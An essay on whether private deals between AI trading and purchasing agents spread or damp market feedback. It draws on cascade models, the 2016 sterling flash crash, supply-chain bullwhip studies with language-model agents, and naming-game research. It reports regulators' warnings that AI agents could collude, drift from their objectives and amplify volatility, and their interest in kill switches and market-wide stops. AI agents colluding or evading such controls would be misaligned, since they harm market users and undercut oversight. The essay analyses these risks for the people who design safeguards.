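The claim that bilateral deals produce no common signal depends on what agents learn about other agents' deals. Useful evidence would include how many agents consult the same broker or price service, and how much their offers change when its estimate changes.

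Researchers need the number of onward deals, the strength of each reaction and the time between deals to judge how far and how fast an action spreads. The average number of onward deals could hide the few suppliers that quote to hundreds of buyers at once. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes automatic brakes on agent markets that could respond to signals such as a rapid rise in how often agents transact. That measure would detect a burst of deals but not how strongly each deal affected the next, and news could cause the same burst without any feedback.

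The claim that nothing else links agents as a shared price would is the hardest to establish, because it requires ruling out every other channel. Testing it means hiding each agent's terms from the others, then adding shared supplies, news, base models and platforms one at a time. No company can run this test alone for a real market, because it can't inspect the agents on the other side of its deals. Reid and colleagues recommend that organisations test their agents together in a shared environment. A company can also build stand-ins for the other side's agents, but the results depend on its guesses about how those agents behave.

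## What a public price does to calm a market

A public price can spread panic from one trader to the next, but it can also calm a market. For example, a price that moves with each trade can stop buyers from copying one another's mistakes. Agents that deal in private avoid the danger of panic spreading through a public price, but they also lose its calming effect.

### Copying when the price stays fixed

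In 1992 the economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch showed how sensible people can all make the same wrong choice. Their paper, *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, describes informational cascades, in which people or agents copy earlier choices and ignore their own information.

Suppose a new storage provider sells one-year contracts at a fixed price of $50. A contract is worth $100 to any buyer if the provider is reliable and nothing if it isn't, and the two are equally likely at first. Purchasing agents decide one at a time whether to sign. Each privately tests the provider and gets the right answer 70% of the time. Agents can see whether earlier agents signed, but not their test results. An agent whose evidence is evenly balanced follows its own test result.

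The first agent signs if its test result is good, because the contract is then worth $70 on average. If the second agent gets a bad result after seeing the first one sign, the two results cancel out and it declines. The first two choices therefore reveal both test results.

If both agents signed, the third agent knows of two good tests. Even if its own test is bad, that cancels only one of them, so the provider is still 70% likely to be reliable and the agent signs. It would also have signed after a good test, so the fourth agent learns nothing from its choice. The fourth agent is in the same position as the third, and so is every agent after it. The reverse happens if the first two agents decline.

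The first two tests are both right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and both wrong with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. They agree in 0.58 of cases, so the copied choice is wrong in about 16% of cascades (0.09/0.58). If the first two agents disagree, their results cancel out and the next two start over, so a cascade almost always begins eventually.

By then, adding more agents doesn't change the chance of a mistake. The thousandth agent still has about a 16% chance of copying one, even though a thousand agents have tested the provider. If the first hundred had shared their results and gone with the majority, they would have been wrong less than 0.01% of the time.

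Because a cascade rests on so little evidence, it is also easy to break. Suppose 500 agents have signed and someone then publishes one bad test result, which cancels one of the two good results behind the cascade. The next agent that gets a bad test of its own has evenly balanced evidence, so it declines.

### How a moving price removes the reason to copy

The provider in this example charged $50 no matter how many agents signed. In *Multidimensional Uncertainty and Herd Behavior in Financial Markets* (1998), Christopher Avery and Peter Zemsky examined what happens when the price can move. In their model, a dealer keeps adjusting the price to the asset's expected value, given all the trades so far.

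Suppose agents can buy or sell the storage contracts through such a dealer. The figures in the table exclude the dealer's margin and are rounded to the nearest dollar.

| Purchases so far | Dealer's price | Value to an agent with a good test | Value to an agent with a bad test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $50 | $70 | $30 |
| 1 | $70 | $84 | $50 |
| 2 | $84 | $93 | $70 |
| 3 | $93 | $97 | $84 |

After two purchases, an agent with a bad test values the contract at $70. At a fixed price of $50 it would buy and join the cascade, but at the dealer's price of $84 it sells. In every row, an agent with a good test values the contract above the price, and one with a bad test values it below. Each agent therefore acts on its own test, each trade reveals a new result, and the price moves towards the contract's true value.

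Copying earlier buyers isn't profitable here because the price already reflects what their purchases revealed. But the same rise from $50 to $84 would trigger a program that buys whenever prices go up. The agents in the table compare the price with their own estimate of value, while price-chasing programs and stop-loss orders respond to the price movement itself. Whether a public price calms a market therefore depends partly on how many traders act on their own estimates of value.

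### When herding returns

The result holds when traders are unsure only about how news affects the asset's value. In Avery and Zemsky's model, herding can return if traders are also unsure whether anything has happened.

Suppose the provider may have changed its equipment last night. The dealer doesn't know, so it treats a few purchases as probably due to chance and raises the price only slightly. An agent that knows about the change takes the same purchases as stronger evidence. It may then value the contract above the dealer's price and buy, even if its own information suggests a lower value. This herding need not distort the price much, because the dealer allows for the possibility that buyers are following one another.

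The price can be badly wrong for a time if traders are also unsure how good other traders' information is. A run of purchases by people who know little may look just like one by experts. If traders mistake it for expert buying, the price can rise well above the true value before it falls back.

AI agents could add to this uncertainty. Brunnermeier (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* that agents can learn how people think and respond, while people may be unable to understand or predict the agents. Brunnermeier expects this to make prices harder to interpret. If people can't tell why agents are buying, they can't tell how much a rising price reveals about value, and the protection against herding weakens.

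Critics of cascade models argued that herds disappear once prices can move, or once investors can choose how much to invest, because the size of a stake reveals how confident the investor is. In *Financial Crises as Herds* (2003), a staff report of the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, V. V. Chari and Patrick Kehoe found that herds return in both cases if investors can choose when to act instead of taking turns.

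A price can reflect only the information that people have traded on. An investor who is free to wait may prefer to see what others do first. If many wait, the price contains little information, and the first few trades may prompt the rest to act together.

A moving price removes one reason for purchasing agents to copy each other, but it can't guarantee that they will use their own information. They are usually free to wait for another agent to move first, and software can watch continuously for that move and follow it within seconds.

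### What private deals hide

A cascade also needs choices that others can see. If every deal is fully private, no agent can copy another, and each can rely only on its own test.

With 1,000 agents and tests that fail independently, about 300 agents will choose wrongly. That is worse on average than a cascade, where later agents are wrong about 16% of the time. But the number of wrong choices will nearly always be between 250 and 350, whereas a cascade leaves almost everyone right or almost everyone wrong.

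| What agents can see | Average error rate | Chance that almost all are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Only their own test | 30% | Almost none |
| Earlier choices at a fixed price | About 16% | About 16% |

Private deals therefore protect against this kind of collective mistake but lead to more individual ones. The protection depends on the tests failing independently, and they may not if the agents use the same model or the same data.

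The conditions for a cascade are common where agents shop. An online store's prices are fixed in the short run, and its bestseller list shows what other customers chose. Business suppliers often advertise their best-known customers but keep the terms secret, so other buyers can see who signed but not whether the customer paid full price or got a large discount because of doubts about quality. In both cases, buyers see enough to start copying each other, and no public price goes up to discourage them.

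### The night the pound fell 9%

Cascade models describe buyers who want to know what something is worth. A public price also matters to dealers, who must quote prices to customers all day and avoid being stuck with what they buy. The pound's sudden fall on 7 October 2016 shows what can happen when dealers lose that price.

Most currency trading happens over the counter, directly between two parties. A company that needs dollars usually asks a bank for a quote, so the same currency can trade at different prices at the same moment. The bank acts as a dealer, buying from some customers and selling to others, but it has no duty to keep quoting.

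This market still has public prices. Futures on the pound trade on an exchange in Chicago, and data services publish the rates that banks quote. Dealers use these as reference prices to guide the terms of private deals.

At about seven minutes past midnight in London, the pound began to fall sharply against the dollar. It was early morning in Asia, when fewer people trade pounds. The fall triggered an automatic pause in futures trading, which removed a reference price that some dealers' systems relied on. Bilateral trading continued, but dealers offered much worse prices or stopped quoting. The pound lost about 9% and then recovered most of it within 21 minutes of the start of the fall.

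*Flash Crash in an OTC Market* (Schroeder, Allan and colleagues, 2018), a study for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, examined confidential reports of 1.35 million derivatives trades from the two weeks around the crash. Most were forwards, which are agreements to exchange currency later at a price fixed now. The reports covered an estimated 90% of the market for pound-dollar derivatives. They included 43,579 participants but only 47,204 pairs that traded with each other, so each participant had about two trading partners on average. Most customers dealt with one or two of a small number of large banks.

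| Measure | Normal times | During the crash |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of buying £1 million from dealers and selling it back | £54 | £3,211 |
| Typical gap between a deal's price and the average, per £1 million | £369 | £5,261 |
| Gap between published buying and selling rates, per £1 million | £364 | £594 |
| Share of trades that dealers made with one another | 61% | 2% |

The cost of dealing rose about sixtyfold, but the gap between published rates grew by less than two thirds. These figures come from related markets and measure slightly different things, so they are not directly comparable. Still, someone watching only the published gap would have had little idea how expensive and uneven the private deals had become.

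Dealers' trading dropped to less than 1% of its usual value. Hedge funds, asset managers and other financial firms bought instead, though at worse prices for the sellers. These firms took part in 98% of trading by value, up from 35%. More than half of their trades were with ordinary companies and private individuals, who were mainly selling.

The reports contain about 1,450 trades a minute during the crash, compared with fewer than 100 in normal times. The published averages imply that a typical trade shrank from more than £1 million to about £32,000. This would fit a rush of stop-loss orders from small investors, although the reports do not record why anyone traded.

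### Why dealers stepped back

A dealer that buys £10 million from a customer normally sells it on quickly, often to another dealer. If other dealers stop trading, it has to hold the pounds while their value falls, and each further 1% drop costs it £100,000. It can protect itself by offering customers a lower price, buying less or not quoting at all. During the crash, dealers could offset only 31% of their customers' trades. Schroeder and colleagues conclude that the cost of holding unwanted currency helps explain why dealers withdrew.

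The study also tested whether dealers withdrew because they feared their customers knew something they didn't. It measured how much each group's trades had moved the price ten seconds later, since trades by well-informed people should have a lasting effect. Dealers were better informed than their customers, so this fear doesn't seem to explain the withdrawal. The study suggests that dealers may have had an advantage because they set the price in each negotiation.

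They also found feedback between forwards and the spot market, where people exchange currency immediately. Changes in prices, volatility and trading costs in each market helped predict later changes in the other. The proposed explanation is that dealers in one market learn from prices in the other. When spot prices become less reliable, forward dealers face more uncertainty and quote worse terms. That makes forward prices less reliable, so spot dealers also pull back.

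The evidence is stronger for one half of this loop because the data identified traders only in the derivatives market. The researchers could test whether dealers there learned from spot prices, but not whether spot traders learned from derivatives prices. A common cause that reached one market slightly before the other could also explain the timing of the changes.

Research at the Bank of England by Joseph Noss and colleagues (2017) found that trades alone do not explain the size of the fall. Dealers can also move a price by changing their quotes, even if nobody trades. If dealers withdraw, each remaining sale moves the price further, which raises the loop gain.

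The Bank for International Settlements' *The sterling 'flash event' of 7 October 2016* (2017) attributes the pound's fall to a combination of factors, giving significant weight to the time of day and to mechanical amplifiers, including trades that hedge options. Suppose a bank has sold options that pay out if the pound falls. To cover the possible payout, it might need to have sold a total of £40 million when the pound is at $1.26 and £60 million when it is at $1.24. The two-cent fall then forces it to sell another £20 million, which may push the pound lower.

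### Does the crash count against separate deals?

The pound's crash shows that bilateral trading does not by itself prevent a runaway fall in price. The pound is one of the most heavily traded currencies in the world, yet it lost almost a tenth of its value in minutes in a market where most trades were private agreements between two parties. Part of the problem was that dealers in that market became reluctant to trade with one another.

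But this market did have public prices. A stop-loss order needs a market rate to trigger it, and a bank that hedges options needs one to work out how much to sell. Those reactions could spread because many traders were following much the same exchange rate. We can therefore learn little from this case about how agents would behave if they had never had a common price to follow.

The futures pause can also be read both ways. It may have made matters worse because dealers had built their systems around a price that suddenly disappeared. Agents that have never relied on such a price can't lose it in a crisis. But they would have no outside check on a bad quote even on an ordinary day, and might break off negotiations whenever quotes looked strange.

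The crash is much better evidence against the claim that bilateral deals are enough to prevent feedback than against the claim that removing a public price weakens feedback. Researchers can't test the second claim with the currency market alone, because they would need a comparable market in which stop-loss orders, option hedges and dealers' quotes did not depend on a shared rate.

It is also unclear how much lasting harm such events do. The BIS described the pound's fall as one of a series of flash events that had spread to more markets. Most had been short-lived and had no immediate consequences for financial stability, although they might undermine confidence. A company that had to exchange money during those 21 minutes could still have lost a lot.

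### Seeing trouble and stopping it

A public price also lets outsiders see that something has gone wrong. If storage that normally trades at $20 a terabyte suddenly sells for $40 on an exchange, every trader and regulator can notice. If one company's agent privately agrees to pay $40, even the company may think it was just poor bargaining. A hundred companies could make the same mistake in one afternoon before anyone compared their contracts.

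Exchanges use public prices to trigger circuit breakers, rules that automatically pause or limit trading after an extreme move. In the flash crash of 2010, a circuit breaker paused trading for five seconds, during which buyers returned. The pause in sterling futures was less helpful because it stopped only one part of the market. Dealers and their customers could keep trading, but with less information.

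These cases suggest that a pause works best when it covers the place where most trading happens. This lesson is tentative because it rests on two events, and the pound's fall came at a quiet hour, when fewer buyers were available to return. Still, a pause on one platform could cause similar trouble for purchasing agents if deals elsewhere relied on that platform's prices.

Regulators could instead require companies to report their private deals. The reports on sterling derivatives show some of the difficulties. Both sides had to report each trade, and they sometimes gave different times for it. Schroeder and colleagues wrote software to match the two versions and remove errors, and published their findings 20 months after the crash. The reports helped them work out what had happened, but an automatic pause needs reliable information within seconds.

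The Bank of England has begun to consider how authorities might stop AI agents across a whole market. In a June 2026 speech, *Agents of change*, Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, warned that agents could amplify volatility in a crisis if they respond alike to the same prompts or triggers (Breeden, 2026). Breeden said the danger would be greater if the agents' objectives drifted away from their original goals or from those of public policy.

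The speech widens the question from whether each firm uses its models well to whether the system can "observe and contain their resulting behaviours". On an exchange, a public price helps with both, because it makes unusual behaviour visible and movements in it can trigger a circuit breaker.

Breeden raised market-wide stops as a research question, not a proposal. The Bank is working with the BIS and Germany's central bank on simulations to find out which features of an agent's design could lead to herding. Breeden said this work could also explore whether markets need guardrails like circuit breakers or kill switches, which would limit or stop trading everywhere if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. Other possibilities include making markets more resilient and building public policy goals into the agents' objectives.

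Breeden discussed agents that shop and pay separately from agents that trade in financial markets. For shopping agents, the main concerns were how users give consent, who is liable for mistaken or fraudulent payments, and how to prevent companies from creating incompatible systems. Breeden raised the idea of a market-wide stop only for financial trading, which exchanges can already halt.

Jonathan Hall returned to the subject of trading agents in *Principals and Agents*, a speech he gave on 11 November 2026. Hall is a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for risks to the financial system. *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that he warned autonomous agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers. The last of these dangers was clearly visible in 2016,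 when dealers withdrew.

In a May 2024 speech, Hall had already called for controls inside trading firms. Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?* describes Hall's concern about "deep trading agents", AI systems that act partly on their own and that human traders may not fully understand. Hall wanted these systems to have stop limits, human oversight and a kill switch, and warned that heads of trading would be responsible if anything went wrong.

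A kill switch at one firm is easier to arrange than a market-wide stop, because the firm knows which agents it runs and can turn them off. But the switch may not help when a thousand firms' agents each make a small sale that seems sensible, because each firm may see no reason to use it. If many firms do turn off their agents at once, they may also remove buyers that the market needs, as some trading firms' automatic pauses did in 2010.

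Official interest in stopping AI systems grew during the autumn. In September Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, called for an AI kill switch ahead of regulation (Popowicz, *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*, 2026). In November the Financial Policy Committee said that safeguards should develop as agents gain authority and independence (Business Quarter, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*, 2026). The committee considered agents that respond to similar information, which is roughly a common cause, and agents that interact across institutions, which is roughly feedback.

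The committee still regards the use of AI agents in the most important financial functions as limited. Business Quarter reports that in an October survey by the Bank and the FCA, about 80% of the financial firms that completed the full survey used agents to support decisions that people controlled, 46% had agents that could act within set restrictions, and only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. Fully autonomous agents therefore do little real trading on which a market-wide stop could be tested.

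Stopping agents also leaves open who would trade in their place. Brunnermeier recommends dividing markets into segments in a way that preserves a human fallback, which would give people somewhere to trade if they could no longer understand or rely on the agents. But the fallback needs enough buyers and sellers who still know how to judge a price, and they may be hard to keep if agents do nearly all the trading on ordinary days.

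## How reactions spread when agents deal only in pairs

Supply chains are a better test of whether feedback builds without any common signal than the pound's crash, because currency traders had such a signal. A factory may see only its distributors' orders, and a distributor only its shops' orders, with no published figure that they all follow. Even so, swings in orders tend to grow as they pass from firm to firm.

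### Why orders swing more at each step

Executives at Procter & Gamble noticed this pattern with Pampers. Families bought nappies at a fairly constant rate, but shops' orders to wholesalers varied considerably, and wholesalers' orders to Procter & Gamble varied even more. The executives called this the bullwhip effect, according to Chen, Drezner and colleagues in *The Bullwhip Effect*, a book chapter. In *Quantifying the bullwhip effect in a simple supply chain* (2000), the same researchers showed that ordinary forecasting is enough to produce it.

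Suppose a shop orders from its supplier every week and the goods take L weeks to arrive. The shop forecasts weekly sales by averaging the last p weeks. It aims to have enough goods in stock or on the way to cover L weeks of forecast sales. So each week it orders what it has just sold, plus any increase in that target or minus any decrease.

Let L = 2 and p = 4, and suppose sales have been steady at 100 cases a week. One week the shop sells 108, then sales return to 100. In the busy week, its average rises by 2, so its target rises by 4 and it orders 112 cases. Four weeks later the busy week drops out of the average, the target falls by 4 and the shop orders 96. Orders therefore varied by 16 cases, twice as much as sales.

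If D is sales and q is the order, the shop's rule in week t is

q(t) = (1 + L/p) × D(t − 1) − (L/p) × D(t − p − 1).

Variance measures how widely a quantity swings, as the average squared distance from its mean. If sales in different weeks are independent, the variance of orders divided by the variance of sales is

(1 + L/p)² + (L/p)² = 1 + 2L/p + 2L²/p².

With L = 2 and p = 4, this is 1.5² + 0.5² = 2.5, so the typical swing (the square root of the variance) grows by about 58%.

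Chen and colleagues give the formula as a minimum, because a shop that keeps re-estimating its safety stock will vary its orders even more. Michna (2014), in *The Bullwhip Effect in the AR(1) Demand Structure*, derived the same expression in a different way and found that it is exact when the shop does not re-estimate its safety stock. The formula assumes that a shop can return unwanted goods for free, but simulations suggest that this assumption makes little difference. If a busy week tends to follow another busy week, orders swing less than the formula predicts.

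The growth in variance depends on the ratio of L, the delivery time, to p, the number of past periods averaged in the forecast. Averaging eight weeks of sales instead of four cuts the growth from a factor of 2.5 to about 1.6, and halving the delivery time has the same effect. Fast software could raise the ratio. If an agent updates its forecast every day from the previous day's sales alone, while goods still take 14 days to arrive, L/p is 14 and the variance of its orders is 421 times that of sales.

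The bullwhip effect described so far is amplification rather than reflexive feedback, because orders travel in one direction and stop at the factory. A shortage can create feedback even if no one sees a price. Chen and colleagues explain that a shop may inflate its order if it expects the supplier to ration goods according to how much each customer asks for. That leaves less for other customers, and those who receive less than they wanted have reason to inflate their own orders.

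Having many customers steadies a supplier's total orders somewhat, as long as the customers' sales vary independently. Suppose 100 shops each sell 100 cases a week, with a typical swing of 10 cases. Independent swings largely cancel, so total sales vary by about 1% and total orders by about 1.6%. If a common cause moves all the shops' sales together, total sales vary by 10% and orders by almost 16%. The bullwhip effect multiplies the variation in sales by about 1.6 in both cases, but that variation is ten times larger when the shops' sales move together.

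### What sharing demand data cures

The obvious remedy is to let every firm see what final customers buy. Chen and colleagues compared a chain that shares this information with one that doesn't. The table shows the variance of each firm's orders as a multiple of the variance of customer demand, calculated from their formulas for a chain of four firms, each with L = 2 and p = 4.

| Firm | Sees only its customer's orders (minimum) | Sees final customer demand |
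|---|---|---|
| Retailer | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Wholesaler | 6.25 | 5 |
| Distributor | 15.6 | 8.5 |
| Factory | 39.1 | 13 |

Without shared data, each firm bases its forecast on orders that already include the stock adjustments of the firm below. The growth therefore multiplies to 2.5 × 2.5 × 2.5 × 2.5, or about 39. With shared data, every firm uses the same forecast and only the delivery times add up. For the factory, L becomes 8 and the formula gives 1 + 4 + 8 = 13.

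Sharing data stops firms from mistaking one another's stock adjustments for real demand. But each firm still changes its own stock target whenever the forecast moves, so the swings in orders keep growing up the supply chain. Sharing data also doesn't stop firms from inflating orders in a shortage, or from ordering a truckload at once instead of a little each week.

Temporary price cuts also make orders uneven, because customers stock up during a promotion and then buy little for a while. A visible price can therefore start a swing that grows through private orders. The demand data is also a common signal, but it makes the chain steadier. Whether a common signal calms or destabilises a market depends on what information it gives agents and what they would otherwise have to guess.

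### Language-model agents in the beer game

Business schools have taught the bullwhip effect since the 1960s with the beer game, in which four players act as the retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory of a beer supply chain. Every week each player decides how many cases to order. Only the retailer sees customer demand, and the players can't talk to each other.

*Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) tested language-model agents in all four roles. An order took one week to reach the supplier, and the beer took another two to arrive. Holding a case in stock cost $0.50 a week, and each case owed to a customer cost $1. Customers bought four cases a week for the first four weeks and eight a week after that. The researchers ran the 25-week game 30 times with each model.

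| Model | Average cost of the whole chain | Most expensive run | Typical variation between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | $3,927 | $8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | $4,026 | $8,912 | 52% |
| Qwen-3 4B | $1,585 | $2,847 | 26% |

In a 20-week version, GPT-5 mini's chains cost $2,142 on average, compared with $3,207 for 11 student teams. But a few teams with very high costs pulled up the students' average, and seven of the 11 had lower costs than GPT-5 mini's average. The researchers had already excluded a twelfth team, whose costs passed $200,000. GPT-4o mini, an older model, did much worse than the students, at $7,093.

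The more important result for stability came from a test in which customers bought exactly four cases every week, so any variation between runs had to come from the agents. Retailers' orders varied modestly, but the variation increased up the supply chain and over time. A slightly odd order changed the next firm's stock, which changed that firm's later orders, and so on. Long and colleagues call this "agent bullwhip", and it can start without a public price, a headline or a change in demand.

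Reducing the agents' randomness did not fix the problem. Orders still varied widely when each decision was the most common answer among 10 or even 100 attempts. The researchers attribute this to poor ordering habits, such as overreacting to unfilled orders and forgetting about beer already on its way. All four agents ran on the same model, so the same habits led to bad decisions throughout the chain. Each firm then passed its mistakes to the next through its orders.

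Telling agents the current customer demand cut costs by 18% for GPT-5 mini and 25% for Llama 4 Maverick. Adding five weeks of demand history and an analysis of its ups and downs helped GPT-4o mini but made the newer models do worse than with current demand alone. Information about stock often strengthened the bullwhip effect. It seems to affect human players differently. In experiments by Rachel Croson and Karen Donohue, recounted in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025), sharing stock levels weakened the effect but didn't end it.

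A spending limit was simpler and worked well. For Qwen-3 4B, it cut average costs by 22% and reduced the variation between runs from 26% to 12%. However, the limit was twice total customer demand, which a real company would have to estimate in advance.

Training helped only when it pooled the firms' experience. Long and colleagues trained one version of Qwen-3 4B on the experience of all four roles. Its average cost fell to $952, and its most expensive run cost $1,353. They also trained a separate model for each firm on that firm's costs alone, which is closer to what competing companies would do, but these agents did worse than the untrained ones.

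Unlike purchasing agents, players in the beer game can't switch suppliers, negotiate or ask why an order is so large. Real firms' agents would also differ from each other. *LLMs for Supply Chain Management* (2025) uses a 24-week version of the game in which agents have different attitudes to risk, and *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026) mixes agents that reason simply with agents that consider the whole supply chain. Newer models may also order more sensibly, as GPT-5 mini did compared with GPT-4o mini.

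### When having few partners makes an agent easier to tip

An agent can change the size of an order by any amount, but some reactions are all or nothing, such as dropping a supplier or no longer accepting a payment method. Watts (2002), in *A simple model of global cascades on random networks*, modelled how such decisions spread. In the model, each agent watches only its own partners and switches once a share f of them have switched.

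Suppose agents stop accepting a payment method when at least 20% of their partners have stopped. An agent with four partners stops after just one of them does, because one partner is 25% of the total. An agent with 20 partners stops only after four of them have. In general, if the threshold is a share f, a single partner can tip any agent with at most 1/f partners. Watts called such agents vulnerable, as *Local cascades induced global contagion* explains.

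A single failure can spread across a large network only if enough vulnerable agents deal with one another. *Contagion on complex networks with persuasion* gives the condition for this in Watts's model. The table shows how many others each newly tipped agent tips on average in the early stages, derived from that condition for a large network in which agents are linked at random and f is 20%.

| Average number of partners | Others tipped by each tipped agent | Can one failure spread widely? |
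|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | No |
| 1 | 0.98 | No |
| 2 | 1.71 | Yes |
| 4 | 1.73 | Yes |
| 6 | 0.91 | No |
| 10 | 0.10 | No |

When agents have fewer than about one partner each, the network breaks into small pieces and a failure cannot spread far. When they have more than about six, most agents have so many steady partners that one failure hardly affects them. Whitney gives the same two reasons for the limits in *Exploring Watts' Cascade Boundary*.

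Sparse contact can therefore help a failure spread. If one of an agent's four partners fails, the agent sees a quarter of its contacts fail and concludes that something is badly wrong. If it could see all 1,000 agents in its market, it would see only 0.1% of them fail. A public count of how many others have switched would calm agents like this, at least while the number is small.

In the earlier loop of bargaining losses, each extra onward deal raised the loop gain because the agent treated every new counterparty equally harshly, no matter how many it had. In Watts's model, each additional partner reduces the influence of the others. Whether having more partners strengthens or weakens the feedback therefore depends on whether an agent responds to each bad experience or to the share of its experiences that are bad.

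The protection also fails if many agents switch at once, so a common cause can start a cascade that no single failure could. Suppose a quarter of all agents stop accepting the payment method after reading the same news report. An agent with 100 partners will probably find that more than 20 of them have stopped, so it stops too.

### How pairs of agents settle on one convention

In Watts's model, the researcher decides how agents react. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) instead lets language models choose their own reactions, in an exercise called the naming game. Each run used 24 copies of one model. The program repeatedly chose two at random, and each picked a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't.

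Each agent could see only its own last five meetings. Its instructions did not mention a group, and it earned nothing extra if the whole group agreed. Even so, each group of Llama 3, Llama 3.1 or Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents settled on a single letter by the fifteenth round, while groups of Llama 2 agents took longer. Groups of 200 agreed about as quickly as groups of 24.

The agents agreed because of reflexive feedback. In a version with two letters, Q and M, Llama 3.1 agents with no memory of earlier meetings chose each letter about half the time, so without meeting they would have stayed divided. An agent almost always repeated its letter after a match and switched to its partner's after a mismatch, so each meeting affected what both agents did in later ones.

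The agents' shared model was a common cause that affected which letter groups settled on through feedback. When a Llama 3.1 agent had played M against one partner's Q and then Q against another partner's M, it chose M next in 85% of cases. With the letters swapped, it chose Q in only 45%. This bias did not show in the agents' first choices, but it made groups more likely to settle on M.

Larger groups follow such a bias more reliably. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, found that chance strongly influenced which word won in small groups, but in large groups the same word won every time. The winner also depended on the model. Offered "her" and "his", groups of Qwen and Phi agents settled on "her", while GPT-4o and Llama groups settled on "his". Individual agents of all four models started with nearly the same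 preferences, so testing one agent alone would not have revealed the difference.

### Whether the agents already knew the answer

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, objected that the models may just have been repeating material from their training data, which probably includes decades of research on games like this. They showed the rules to 14 models, ten times each. Most identified a coordination game and answered that the best move after a match is to repeat it, but fewer predicted that everyone would converge.

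They also objected to a rule in the simulation's code that cuts an agent's word list down to the matching word after a success. In their view, this makes it trivial that the agent uses the same word again.

*Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (Flint Ashery et al., 2025) argues that this rule is a standard part of the game and doesn't explain agreement across a whole group. Different pairs first match on different words, so the group would stay divided if every agent stuck to its first success. Flint Ashery and colleagues also asked several models whether they were playing one opponent or a whole population. The models always answered one opponent, so they did not seem to recognise that they were in a group experiment.

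The study's strongest evidence comes from groups that abandoned a word they had settled on. Adding enough agents that always used a different word made the whole group switch to it, even though the textbook strategy is to keep a word that works. The share needed ranged from 2% to 67% of the group, depending on the model and the word. Some Llama 3.1 groups abandoned an established word without any such agents.

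These results show that the agents responded to their partners, but the agents may have learned how to respond in training. That may matter little for market stability, since agents that coordinate because they have read about coordination will still do so when a company deploys them. The objection is more serious for predictions about real purchasing, where an agent may not recognise any familiar game. It also applies to the beer game, a standard classroom exercise.

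The naming game gives agents points for matching, which is a bigger obstacle to applying the result to markets. Two agents gain from using the same payment method or contract template, so the game is a reasonable model of how such standards spread. But a buyer and seller haggling over price want opposite things, and neither gains just because other pairs agreed on the same figure. That fits the lack of a going rate in Anthropic's small marketplace.

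### What fewer partners change

In those experiments any agent could meet any other. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when agents have only a few regular partners. Running language models for 100,000 agents would have cost too much, so the researchers used stored tables of how likely GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, QwQ-32B and Phi-4 are to choose each of two words given any recent history.

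The simulations covered groups of 1,000 to 100,000 agents on four kinds of network. In one, any two agents could meet. In the sparsest, each agent had exactly four partners. The other two were in between, and one of them had hubs, a few agents with far more partners than the rest. A group counted as agreed when more than 98% of recent meetings ended in a match.

Groups usually took longer to agree when each agent had fewer partners. With four partners per agent, QwQ groups took 1.3 to 12.2 times as long as when any agent could meet any other. With 16, they took at most 1.8 times as long. GPT-4o and Phi-4 groups also took longer with fewer partners. Llama groups showed no consistent pattern, and they agreed on some words fastest when agents had the fewest partners.

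The slowdown rarely stopped conventions from spreading. The study paired four models with 11 word choices, and in 42 of the 44 combinations every group reached agreement on every network. In one of the two exceptions, sparse contact helped a convention spread. Llama groups choosing between "young" and "old" never agreed when any agent could meet any other, but always did when each agent had four fixed partners. Agreement disappeared again when the researchers kept reshuffling the partners. It therefore depended on lasting relationships, which companies tend to have with their suppliers.

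In 40 of the 42 combinations, the same word usually won on every network. Both exceptions were GPT-4o groups. Given "she" and "he", they nearly always chose "she" when any agent could meet any other, but groups of 100,000 always chose "he" when each agent had four partners.

Groups on sparse networks were also often easier to overturn. To make Phi-4 groups abandon the word they usually favoured, the researchers had to commit about 29% of agents to the other word when any two agents could meet, but only 13% when each agent had four partners. Llama groups were harder to overturn on sparse networks. On the network with hubs, the position of the committed agents mattered more than their number. Across all models, the median share needed was 3% when they occupied the hubs and 35% when they occupied the least connected positions.

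None of these simulations included a public display of which word was winning, so they can't show how much such a display would have sped up agreement. They compare agents that have many possible partners with agents that have few, and all contact is in pairs. The models are also old by late 2026, and a stored table can't detect that something odd is happening and pause to ask about it.

Within those limits, sparse contact is better at delaying a shared convention than at preventing one. The length of the delay depends on how often agents deal. The Llama groups that needed fixed partners to agree on "young" or "old" typically took 64 rounds with 1,000 agents and 79 with 100,000. An agent has two meetings a round on average, so 79 rounds means about 158 meetings. That would take about five months at one deal a day, which is long enough for people to notice a bad convention and change it, but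 only about eight hours at three minutes a deal.

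## News that every agent reads at once

News can reach every agent directly, whereas a convention in the naming game had to spread from pair to pair, which could take dozens of rounds. If a thousand purchasing agents check the same news service every few minutes, they can all learn almost at once that a supplier has lost customers' data. The report can then influence all their decisions, even if they share no public price.

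*Agentic Microphysics* (2026) placed language-model agents on a small simulated social network with a shared news feed. It concludes that changing the order of the items could shift the attention of many otherwise different agents at the same time.

Agents also have private information, such as their own quotes and their past experience with a supplier. The more weight they give to news relative to this information, the more closely the news synchronises them.

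### Why agents give public news extra weight

Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, worked out this weight for agents that each want their action to fit the true state of the world and to stay close to the average action of the others. A number r, between 0 and 1, measures how much each agent cares about matching the others.

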